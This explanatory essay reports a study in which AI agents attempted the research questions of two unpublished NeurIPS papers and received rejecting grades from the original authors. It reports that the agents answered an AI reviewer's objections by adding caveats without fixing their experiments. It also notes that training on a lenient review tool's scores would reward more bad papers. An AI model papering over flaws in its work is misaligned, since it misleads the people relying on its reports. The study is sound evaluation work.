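Finding an odd pattern is a small part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a larger part. They gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answers online or memorised them in training.

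One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and access to the web.

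The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the graders gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures to poor judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded this agent, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on results from small datasets, and left more than half of their budgets for model use unspent.

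Each agent could send its drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a reviewer, and over fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the second paper, it raised nearly the same objection as Nguyen, that failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove there is nothing to find. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

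A reviewer that can recognise bad research could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about this because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. A simple check would be to show the reviewer the original authors' papers. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and a model trained on that tool's scores would have learned to write more papers like these.

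The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. That probably didn't decide the outcome, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone is grounds for rejection. A bigger problem is that two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though a further run on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Stronger models have appeared since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

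The study tests an ability that AI would need to go beyond human knowledge, but it doesn't directly test whether AI can do so, because people had already answered both questions. A perfect score would have meant matching them. Limited access to new evidence doesn't explain the agents' failure. Experiments in AI run on computers, so the agents needed no robots or samples and could get a result within hours, but they still made poor use of the evidence.

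Access to experiments was evidently not enough for these agents to produce good research. But the agents' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so neither was the continually learning system that Silver and Sutton want. A fairer test of their proposal would be to train a model on the outcomes of many such projects and then give it a new question. That training would be very slow, because each attempt takes six days and experts need days more to grade each paper.
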